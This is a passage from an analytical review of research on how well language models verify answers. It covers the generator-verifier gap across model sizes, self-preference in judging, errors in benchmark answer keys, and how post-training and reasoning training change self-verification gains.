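The diagonal shows self-verification, where the gap changes little after the first step up in model size. Within each row, a larger verifier always improves accuracy more. In the last column, the 72-billion-parameter verifier adds 21.6 points to the weakest generator's accuracy but only 2.28 to its own (the paper's main results give 2.08).

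The generator's higher accuracy explains only part of that fall. Filtering by the largest verifier multiplied the weakest generator's odds of a correct answer by about 2.6. When the largest model filtered its own answers, the factor was about 1.2, though a factor of 2.6 would have raised its accuracy by about 10 points. Its errors were probably harder to detect, as Song and colleagues suggest. It may also have answered each question more consistently, which leaves less for a filter to remove, so the drop from 2.6 to 1.2 probably overstates how much harder the errors became to detect.

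The evidence is stronger for the effect of verifier size than for that of generator size. Song and colleagues made four such grids, covering two model families and two verification methods, and a larger verifier helped more in every row with one exception. They state that a larger generator reduces the gap under any fixed verifier, but this held much less reliably. For example, when Llama-2 models gave reasoned scores, the 13-billion-parameter verifier added between 0.8 and 1.0 points regardless of which model had produced the answers.

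### How much depends on the test

The trend also depends heavily on how the models verify. With multiple-choice scoring and a fixed share of answers kept, filtering added 7.4 points for Qwen-1.5 7B, subtracted 5.6 for the 14B model and 2.0 for the 32B model, and added 4.8 for the 72B model. Tournament results were just as erratic, with relative gaps of 12%, −5% and 32% for the three largest models. Even under reasoned scoring, raising the cutoff from 8 to 9 changed the relative gap of Qwen-1.5 7B from 5.5% to −0.35%.

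Song and colleagues limit their claim to "certain verification methods". That describes their data fairly, but it is hard to refute as a prediction because any method that shows no trend falls outside the claim. They also report results at the best-performing cutoffs, which nobody could identify without the true answers.

No single verification method captured everything a model could detect. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed multiple-choice, yes-or-no and scored verification together, Qwen-2 7B gained 5.5 points, compared with 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 for the three methods alone. A trend under one prompt may therefore partly reflect how well models of different sizes respond to that prompt. Even with the methods combined, the absolute gap fell from 7.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 5.5 at 7 billion and 3.7 at 72 billion.

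Judging each answer only once may exaggerate the effect of size. When the researchers repeated the yes-or-no verdict 64 times per answer, the larger models gave the same verdict almost every time for most answers. If smaller models are less consistent, as this suggests, a majority vote over repeated verdicts would help them more and reduce the effect of size. Song and colleagues left repeated verification to future work.

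Sampling error is a smaller concern for the absolute gap. For yes-or-no verification with Qwen-1.5 7B, the gap had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across 1,320 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points. A gap of 2 points is therefore clearly above zero, but differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring models mean little. The trend also held at other sampling temperatures, which control how varied the answers are, except for one outlier from the 14-billion-parameter model.

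The length limits make the results less informative about current models. Answers and verifications were limited to 512 tokens each, and the prompts for reasoned verification asked for a justification of no more than 50 words, which left little room to redo the calculation. The token limit could also have created errors on MATH that were easy to detect, since a long solution might be cut off before it reached an answer. On GSM8K, the scoring prompt required the lowest score for any solution without a set closing phrase, so part of the measured gap there may come from detecting bad formatting.

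### Trivia and Sudoku

Model size made no difference to the gap on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest, but filtering by multiple-choice scores never raised it by as much as one percentage point. Results were similar for the other model families, and filtering slightly lowered accuracy for several models.

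This result and Kadavath and colleagues' finding that P(True) was informative on trivia can both be right, because they measure different abilities. A model may be able to distinguish questions it answers reliably from questions where it is guessing, which raises the pooled accuracy of the answers it approves. It may still be unable to tell which of its guesses at a single question is correct, and the GV-gap measures only this ability to compare answers to the same question. Song and colleagues did not report reasoned verification on these questions, so their result doesn't rule out that a model could eliminate some wrong answers by reasoning through related facts.

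Sudoku showed the opposite pattern, with little or no gain for most models and a large gain for a few. Only three models had an absolute gap above one point. Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points, Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 from a base of 1.7%, and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2. Llama-3 70B has as many parameters as Llama-3.1 70B and had almost the same accuracy, but filtering lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. Parameter count and solving ability cannot explain that difference, so something else in the training must have taught one model to check a grid and not the other.

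### What training on the gap does to it

The size of a model's gap also depends on how much earlier training has narrowed it. On GSM8K, the gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds of self-training with yes-or-no reasoned verification. With multiple-choice verification, the gap for Qwen-1.5 7B was almost gone after one round. Self-training with multiple-choice scores changed accuracy on individual questions much more, pushing some close to 0% and others close to 100%, which left little variation to filter. On MATH, the gap took about four rounds to close.

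A stronger judge did not prevent the loss of variety. When Qwen-1.5 72B filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many samples still fell over successive rounds, because the model settled on some wrong answers that the judge accepted. After one round, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than their measured gap, but Song and colleagues traced the excess to better formatting of the final answer.

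The rise in the relative gap with model size does not carry over cleanly to post-trained models. In a smaller test, Song and colleagues found no rise for Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. They did find one for Llama-2-Chat, though with only three models. They point out that some post-training, such as Llama-3.1's, already includes a self-improvement step. This may be one reason for the less consistent trend.

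### Small open models in 2026

More recent work on small models, most of them post-trained, also shows no simple rise with parameter count. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, which contains hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The model then judged that answer true or false, and the relative probability of "True" served as its confidence.

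The table shows the AUROC of this self-check on TruthfulQA under the default prompt, next to the AUROC of the option probability the model computed when choosing its answer.

| Model | Option probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |

The larger Qwen model checked its own answers better than the smaller one, but the largest model tested did no better than guessing. TinyLlama's self-check was worse than guessing, meaning it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. When Phalod reworded the request as an audit, the self-check score of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.548 to 0.620, going from worse than the option probability to slightly better.

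On ARC-Challenge, self-checking was far more useful for some models than for others. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.555 with the option probability to 0.886 with the self-check. The DeepSeek model again did worse with the self-check under both prompts. It is a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so Phalod takes the result as evidence that neither size nor reasoning training automatically makes a model better at judging itself.

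That conclusion is reasonable for quick verdicts, but the DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length before answering, and the test gave it no chance to do so because it took the verdict from the probabilities of a single next token. The test also cannot isolate the effect of scale, because its five models come from four families, were trained differently, and include only one pair that differs mainly in size. The results do not directly contradict the trend in base models either, since the test compared confidence across questions, while Song and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

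## When every verifier judges every generator

As models get larger, they judge answers better, but their own errors also become harder to detect. Self-verification results combine these two effects, which can be separated by having models also judge one another's answers. The table gives made-up TNRs for a small and a large model, each judging its own wrong answers and the other's.

| | Small model's errors | Large model's errors |
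|---|---|---|
| Small verifier | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Large verifier | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The large verifier catches more errors than the small one, whichever model made them, but both verifiers catch fewer of the large model's errors. These differences cancel out on the diagonal, where each model verifies its own output and the result is 0.60 for both. A researcher who measured only self-verification would therefore conclude that size makes no difference. There were hints of both differences in Song and colleagues' four-model grids and in the finding from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that larger models' summaries were harder to fault.

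### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer questions and judge every model's answers, including their own, for 225 pairings. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks. Eight mathematics sets, ranging from school word problems to olympiads, supplied 2,347 questions, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge supplied 1,196, and three tests of reasoning in words supplied 901. Each model answered each question 64 times, and the average success rate across models measured the question's difficulty. When verifying, the models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

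Strong generators fail mostly on hard questions, so in a simple comparison of TNRs, the effect of hard questions could look like the effect of subtle errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated TNR only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per generator for each of these questions, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. For TPR, they did the same with correct answers, using questions that every generator got right at least once.

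As generators improved, TPR rose slightly towards 1 while TNR fell steeply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. It also held for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two Qwen3 models that reason at length, though the reasoning models' TNR seems to have fallen less. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same trend with two other prompts, one of which told it to solve the question before judging the answer.

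Zhou and colleagues ordered the models by accuracy, so a "stronger" generator here need not be a larger one. Accuracy reflects the combined effects of parameter count, pretraining data and post-training. On one set of 181 mathematics questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 95.2%, although GPT-4o is probably many times larger. The grid is good evidence that TNR falls as generators become more accurate, but not that pretraining compute causes the fall.

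### Subtler errors or a more lenient judge

One example from the grid shows how a better generator's error can get past a verifier. The problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the case with an odd sum and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but made no other mistake, and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's reasoning and accepted the answer, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

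To check whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, examine 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. It found these errors less often as generators improved. This supports the idea that strong generators make subtler errors, but GPT-4.1-mini may overlook more mistakes in fluent answers, as the verifiers did. It would then report a decline in surface errors even if their true frequency had stayed the same.

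Verifiers may also have become more lenient. A strong generator's answers probably read better whether they are right or wrong, so a verifier might accept more of both. In a standard model, a verifier accepts every answer whose score exceeds a threshold, and scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. If a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones lowered its threshold until it accepted 83% of wrong answers, it would accept 99.7% of right ones. Its TNR would drop from 0.68 to 0.17 with no loss in its ability to tell right from wrong. Because TPR in the grid approaches 1 for the strongest generators, leniency could account for a good part of the fall in TNR. Checking this would require scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. A stricter threshold would undo a fall caused by leniency, but not one caused by errors the verifier can't detect.

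### What a falling TNR costs

Suppose a generator is right half the time and the verifier's TPR is 0.95. With a TNR of 0.68, precision is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.16) = 0.75, so the verifier gain is 0.25. With a TNR of 0.17, precision is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.415) = 0.53, so nearly half the answers the verifier accepts are wrong and the gain is only 0.03.

In a real comparison, a weak and a strong generator would also differ in accuracy, which affects verifier gain. If the weak generator is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%, with the same TPR and the same two TNRs, the gain falls from 0.26 to 0.02. If TNR had stayed at 0.68, the gain would still have fallen to 0.12. Harder-to-detect errors therefore account for about 0.10 of the 0.24 fall in this example.

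Filtering therefore tends to bring weak and strong generators closer together. On the 181 mathematics questions, which models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Some of this convergence would happen even if both models' errors were equally easy to catch. If the two models had started at 70% and 80.3%, a verifier with a TPR ÷ *F* of 3 for both would have reduced the difference to 4.9 points. The Gemma pair also converged more than is typical. Across all the questions in a subject area, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

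A better verifier doesn't necessarily restore the lost gain. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B and found that GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier shrank as generators improved, and also on the easiest and hardest questions. In all these cases the two verifiers performed similarly because neither produced a gain of more than about 0.1. When judging the strongest generator's answers on the reasoning tests, both had TNRs below 0.5, and Qwen2.5-7B's was higher. GPT-4o stayed slightly ahead in balanced accuracy only because it accepted more correct answers.

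### When better solvers make better verifiers

Averaged over all questions, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own accuracy as a generator. But Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship followed three different patterns, depending on how often the models as a group solved the question.

- On hard questions, with average success between 10% and 30%, better solvers were barely better verifiers. Balanced accuracy on mathematics levelled off at around 0.65, and in the other two subject areas it was flat throughout.
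- On medium questions, between 40% and 50%, the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy questions, between 80% and 90%, balanced accuracy rose steadily until the verifier could solve about 90% of the questions itself, then much more steeply.

Part of that steep rise may occur because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Models of quite different ability therefore bunch together near the top, and any other measure of ability will seem to rise steeply there. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics questions, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1.

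The line is flat on hard questions because verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that can't solve the question will reject correct answers that differ from its own. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and therefore rejected the correct answer of 1/3. GPT-4.1-mini found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard questions. This also explains why TPR fell as questions got harder, while TNR showed no consistent trend with difficulty for ordinary verifiers.

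A verifier that solves the question itself and compares answers can even do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It never accepts a correct answer, so its TPR is 0. If wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it rejects the half that differ from its own choice, so its TNR is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options, the same verifier would reject eight-ninths of wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.44. Zhou and colleagues observed balanced accuracies below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions, many of which had only three or four options. A flat or falling trend on such a benchmark may reflect the number of options more than verification ability.

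### Models and their own errors

A verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem again is likely to repeat the mistake if the wrong answer was its own. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six open vision-language models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each, answered questions from five datasets. The researchers then had every model judge all 20,394 wrong answers, each in a fresh session and without being told which model had written it.

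Some models accept almost anything, and some models' errors look more plausible to every judge. Jin and colleagues used a logistic regression to adjust for both tendencies and for differences between questions. The result was an odds ratio for each verifier, comparing the odds that it accepted its own wrong answers with the odds that it accepted other models' wrong answers. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

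| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra preference for own answers when wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 13.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 0.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 26.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | −1.0 |

If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%. All six ratios were clearly above 1.

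The last column comes from a second experiment, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that tested whether models favour their own work in general. Models favoured their own right answers by 5 to 14 percentage points. This preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but the difference varied widely between models. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main experiment, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally. General self-preference could therefore explain much of the effect for some models.

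The odds ratios may also be too high for a reason unrelated to authorship. A verifier's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas other models' errors include answers to questions it got right, where it has a good chance of spotting the mistake. The regression allows each verifier to find some questions harder than others, which should remove some, but probably not all, of this bias. A stricter test would use only questions that both models got wrong, with different wrong answers.

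Hiding the original answers didn't solve the problem. When the models answered 1,503 of these questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they corrected only 8% and gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 76% of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower check, in which each model compared its original answer with a fresh one, turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image, and answered that question with both answers hidden. Averaged over the datasets, the false-accept rate fell from 73% to 40% and balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%. But TPR also fell, from about 84% to 62%, so part of the drop in false accepts came from the models becoming stricter.

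All six models are small and similar in size, so the study can't show whether models accept their own errors more or less often as they scale. It does show that results on the grid's diagonal, where each model judges its own work, can differ from the rest for reasons other than verifier and generator strength. A model's TNR on its own work is probably a poor guide to how well it would judge another model's.

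### Rival explanations

Zhou and colleagues' matched questions control for most of the effect of question difficulty, but not all of it. A question stays in the set whether a generator gets it wrong 60 times out of 64 or only twice, so the sampled error may be a weak generator's usual answer but a strong generator's rare slip. Rare slips could be easier or harder to catch than consistent errors, so the direction of any remaining bias is unclear.

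Similarity between models could also lower TNR, since a verifier may overlook an error that it would have made itself. The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 occurred when a Qwen verifier judged a different, strong Qwen model instead of a weak Llama model, so some of it may reflect blind spots that the two Qwen models share. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers help more with answers from other model families. But similarity can't explain the whole trend, because verifiers from other families showed it as well.

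Wrong answer keys are a more serious threat to studies of very accurate generators. If the benchmark's reference answer is wrong, a correct response counts as an error, and a verifier that rightly accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Suppose a share *k* of the keys are wrong, the generator's true accuracy is *a* on every kind of question, and no response happens to match a wrong key. The share of marked errors that are actually right is then

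*ka* ÷ [(1 − *k*)(1 − *a*) + *k*].

The table uses *k* = 0.02 and a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a true TNR of 0.68.

| Generator's true accuracy | Marked errors that are right | Measured TNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 15% | 0.58 |
| 0.96 | 32% | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 66% | 0.26 |

The measured TNR falls by more than half across the rows, even though the verifier and the subtlety of the errors stay the same. A weak generator makes so many real errors that a few correct answers marked wrong hardly affect the TNR, but a strong generator makes few real errors while the number of correct answers marked wrong stays the same or rises slightly. Matching mistakes have the same effect even when the key is correct, for instance when a program fails to recognise an equivalent formula. Zhou and colleagues ran several matching programs and two language models to catch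 such cases. Jin and colleagues used a language model to mark answers, and it agreed with an expert on 98 of 100.

Matching questions across generators makes the problem worse. On a question with a wrong key, almost every response counts as an error, so the question nearly always passes a filter that requires every generator to fail at least once. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the filter keeps 200 of the others, the share of wrong keys rises from 2% to 9%. But wrong keys can't explain Zhou and colleagues' main result. If 9% of the keys were wrong, the measured TNR for a generator that always gets those questions right would fall from 0.68 to 0.62. For it to fall to 0.17, about 81% of the matched questions would need wrong keys.

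### What the benchmark audits found

A rate of 2% may be optimistic for difficult benchmarks. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Not every error makes the reference answer wrong, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of problems whose reference answers the review found to be wrong.

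SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, using automated tests to grade the fixes. Three engineers checked each candidate problem before it entered the set of 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

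The 82 or so flawed problems make up 16% of the full benchmark but well over half of the problems that o3 often failed. A verifier that judged o3's rejected fixes by whether the code worked would have correctly accepted many of them, but each acceptance would have counted as a mistake when scored against the tests.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the reference fixes or problem text from memory. A verifier that remembers the reference fix can compare the proposed code with it, so its score would overstate how well it judges unfamiliar work.

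### Remedies and what they lose

Researchers can hold the errors fixed by having every verifier judge the same stored answers, as Jin and colleagues did. Any change in TNR must then come from the verifier. But stored errors go out of date. A new verifier might catch nearly all the errors of a 2023 model but miss most of those that current models make, so TNR could rise on the stored set while falling in use. Later models may also have seen the stored answers in training.

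Planting an error in a correct solution, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did with simple sums, leaves little doubt that the answer is wrong and shows exactly where the mistake is. Researchers can also keep the type of error constant while they change the verifier. But altering one line and leaving the rest is unrealistic, because the solution then contradicts itself, and verifiers catch contradictions most easily. GPT-4o's mistake about the primes was hard to spot because every later step followed from it. A realistic planted error would need later steps that follow from it too, and a TNR measured on cruder errors will probably be too high.

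Matched questions use real errors and control for difficulty, but they exclude every question that at least one generator always gets right. As generators improve, the set shrinks and consists increasingly of the hardest questions and those with wrong answer keys. Adding one strong generator can change which questions remain for all the others, so TNRs from two studies with different generators are not directly comparable.

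Of these remedies, only expert relabelling corrects the keys, but it is expensive, as OpenAI's use of six engineers per problem suggests. Experts can also miss subtle errors. An audit of only the failures, like OpenAI's, can find correct answers marked wrong but not incorrect answers marked right.

Experts have less to review if they check only the answers that the key marks wrong and the verifier accepts. In 10,000 answers from the 96%-accurate generator in the table, the key marks 592 as wrong, of which 400 really are wrong and 192 are right. The verifier accepts about 310 of the 592, and 182 of those are right. Once experts find and remove these 182, the measured TNR rises from 0.48 to 0.69, very close to the true 0.68, with about half the work of checking all 592. The measured TNR is still slightly high because nobody checks the ten or so right answers that the verifier rejected. This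 shortcut depends on a high TPR. If the verifier rejected many right answers, many labeling errors would remain and its measured TNR would be too high.

Relabelling also works well with frozen errors, because the experts' corrected labels also apply to every later verifier. For each new verifier, experts only need to check the answers that it accepts and no earlier verifier accepted.

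## Before and after post-training and reasoning training

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself keeps its pretraining fixed, so any change must come from the training in between. But this training changes both the model's answers and its judgements, so researchers also need to test how it judges other models' answers to separate the two effects.

### Thirty-seven models on nine tasks

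Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested 21 post-trained models and 12 base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, plus four Llama 3 base models. Their description of the experiments omits the Llama models, but the full list in the appendix includes them.

Two of the nine tasks were GSM8K and a set of 963 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Four covered common sense, social science and natural science. The last three were artificial: Sudoku grids with 12 blank cells, products of 4 × 4 matrices, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Generators and verifiers both reasoned in writing before answering.

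Among the post-trained models, larger verifiers were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers, but their false-accept rate often rose with size, for instance when DeepSeek models judged one another. Verifiers that were better at solving the tasks also accepted more wrong answers from their own family, though slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain was largest when models judged other families and smallest when they judged themselves. In self-judging, it didn't increase with the model's own accuracy.

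The advantage of using another family may be larger than these averages, because Lu and colleagues define a family narrowly. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and they also separate a base model from its post-trained version. Their four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Many "other-family" pairs are therefore closely related.

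Gains were higher on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and 3SAT than on the knowledge tests and matrix products. A likely reason for Sudoku and 3SAT is that a model can check each condition separately, which gives it several easy chances to find an error. In theory, answers to these problems are also easier to check than to find, but this can't explain much at the sizes Lu and colleagues used, since their 3SAT problems had at most eight variables and so at most 256 possible answers.

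### Judging answers that resemble their own

To find out why models judge their own family poorly, Lu and colleagues measured the similarity between solutions from 12 post-trained models. They used another model to convert each solution into a vector and compared the vectors' directions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs). Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

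Similarity may partly reflect accuracy here. Two strong models often write similar solutions because both are correct, and strong generators' errors are harder for any verifier to catch. A second analysis largely avoids this problem by measuring similarity as the probability the verifier assigned to the generator's text, then subtracting each generator's average across all verifiers. Differences between generators therefore can't explain the result, though differences between verifiers still might.

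In this second analysis, the false-accept rate again rose with similarity. Verifier gain fell across families (slope −0.183) but rose slightly within them (slope +0.043). Lu and colleagues say these results point in the same direction as the first analysis, but the gain within families does not.

### What changed after post-training

Lu and colleagues used only the Qwen models for the before-and-after comparison, because the Llama base models were too weak and the DeepSeek family had no base versions. Post-training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the gain from self-verification fell and the models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, although they also rejected fewer correct ones. The gain from verifying other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

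Part of the fall in self-verification gain may reflect higher accuracy. The higher false-accept rate shows that something else changed too, but it doesn't show that the models became worse judges, because the base and post-trained models each judged errors made by their own type of model.

The comparison on other families' answers is cleaner, but the base and post-trained Qwen3 models still did not judge quite the same set of answers. Both judged answers from the same 26 models. A base model also judged the six post-trained Qwen3 models, which counted as another family, for a total of 32. A post-trained model also judged the five Qwen3 base models, for a total of 31.

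This swap could raise a verifier's average gain even if its judgement stayed the same. In a made-up example, a verifier with a gain of 0.15 on the shared models, 0.05 on the strong post-trained ones and 0.25 on the weak base ones would see its average rise from 0.13 to 0.17 after the swap. Some of Qwen3's improvement may therefore come from easier answers. The problem is probably smaller for Qwen2.5, where post-training changed accuracy much less. Qwen2.5's gain from judging other families also rose.

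The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning, but the post-trained models had also learned to follow instructions. Base models can fail at a task because they don't follow the required format, both as generators and as verifiers.

### Has checking moved inside generation?

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work while answering. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from self-verification.

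If this explanation is right, a model's self-verification gain could disappear without any loss of judgement. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right and, when it checks its answers, accept 90% of the correct ones and reject 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.73. If the model then learned to check before answering and fixed the 20 errors it can catch, it would get 80 questions right, but a separate self-check would miss all 20 remaining errors. Its false-accept rate would double from 0.5 to 1, and filtering would slightly lower its accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.78. Another verifier that accepted 90% of the correct answers and caught half of the remaining errors would still raise accuracy to 0.88.

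This matches the pattern Lu and colleagues found, but the keyword counts are weak evidence for the cause. A single "wait" counts as self-verification, even if the model then repeats its mistake. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most such checks have little effect on the final answer. With only four families, two high in keywords and two low, any other difference between the newer reasoning models and the older ones could also explain the result. In particular, shared blind spots would produce the same results even if the checks during generation did nothing.

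Researchers could run a better test by preventing the same model from checking its work while it answers, then measuring whether its self-verification gain returns. They could also collect the errors that a model corrects while reasoning and ask it to judge them in a fresh session. If Lu and colleagues are right, the model should catch these errors much more often than the ones left in its final answers.

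The limit on output length may also have made reasoning models look less improvable than they are. Lu and colleagues stopped every output at 8,192 tokens and discarded any that lacked a final answer in the required format. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and it used an average of 7,053 tokens on 2024 AIME problems under a limit of 10,240. An 8,192-token limit would probably have cut off many of its longer attempts.

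Suppose a reasoning model makes 100 attempts, finishes 60 and gets 48 right. Discarding the unfinished attempts gives an accuracy of 80%, so a verifier can add at most 20 percentage points. If they were counted as wrong instead, accuracy would be 48% and a verifier could add up to 52 points. Unfinished verifier outputs were also discarded, which would make the verifiers look better if the longest verdicts were on the hardest answers. These two effects push the measured gain in opposite directions, so the overall bias is unclear.

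### Why base models show a different trend

These results seem to conflict with the rise in the relative GV-gap that Song and colleagues found in larger base models. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, since verifier gain is absolute and their absolute gap showed no clear rise either.

Training is probably part of the explanation too, because the choice of measure can't explain why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking their own work. A gain near zero is usually small by either measure. Song and colleagues' 512-token limit left their base models little room to revise, so the separate check was often the first check an answer received. In Lu and colleagues' study, the post-trained models that rarely checked themselves also gained more from a separate check.

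Larger-scale pretraining may therefore improve a model's ability to notice errors, while reasoning training may teach it to use that ability before it answers. If so, self-verification gain would rise with scale in base models and shrink after reasoning training, while the gain from judging other models would keep rising. This fits both studies and the weaker trend that Song and colleagues found in chat models, but it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring both gains in the same models before and after training, with the same prompts and output limits.

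The trend in base models poorly predicts how much a reasoning model will gain from checking its own answers. A developer who wants those answers checked would do better to use a capable model from a different family.

### Training on answers and training on judgements

In a more controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues took post-trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained two copies of each on the same set of mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers and the other only for correctly judging its own answers. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

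GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt, here eight, and scores each output by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

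For the copies trained on judgements, Chen and colleagues collected new answers from the current model at each step and marked them against the reference solutions. They removed malformed answers and questions that the model never got right, then used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without this balance, a model could earn high rewards by accepting every answer once most of its answers were correct.

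Chen and colleagues then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Before | After answer training | After judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.58 | 45.95 (+0.4) | 62.31 (+16.7) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.82 | 55.19 (−4.6) | 65.69 (+5.9) |
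| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.46 | 68.84 (+4.4) | 69.50 (+5.0) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to generate answers does not improve verification. Their results for the smallest model support this, and they found no improvement in how well it judged its own answers during training. But the conclusion does not hold for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, where answer training produced almost nine-tenths of the improvement that judgement training did. The advantage of judgement training shrank from 16.4 points in the smallest model to 10.5 in the middle one and 0.7 in the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, but these results give little reason to expect that answer training would fail to improve verification in larger models.

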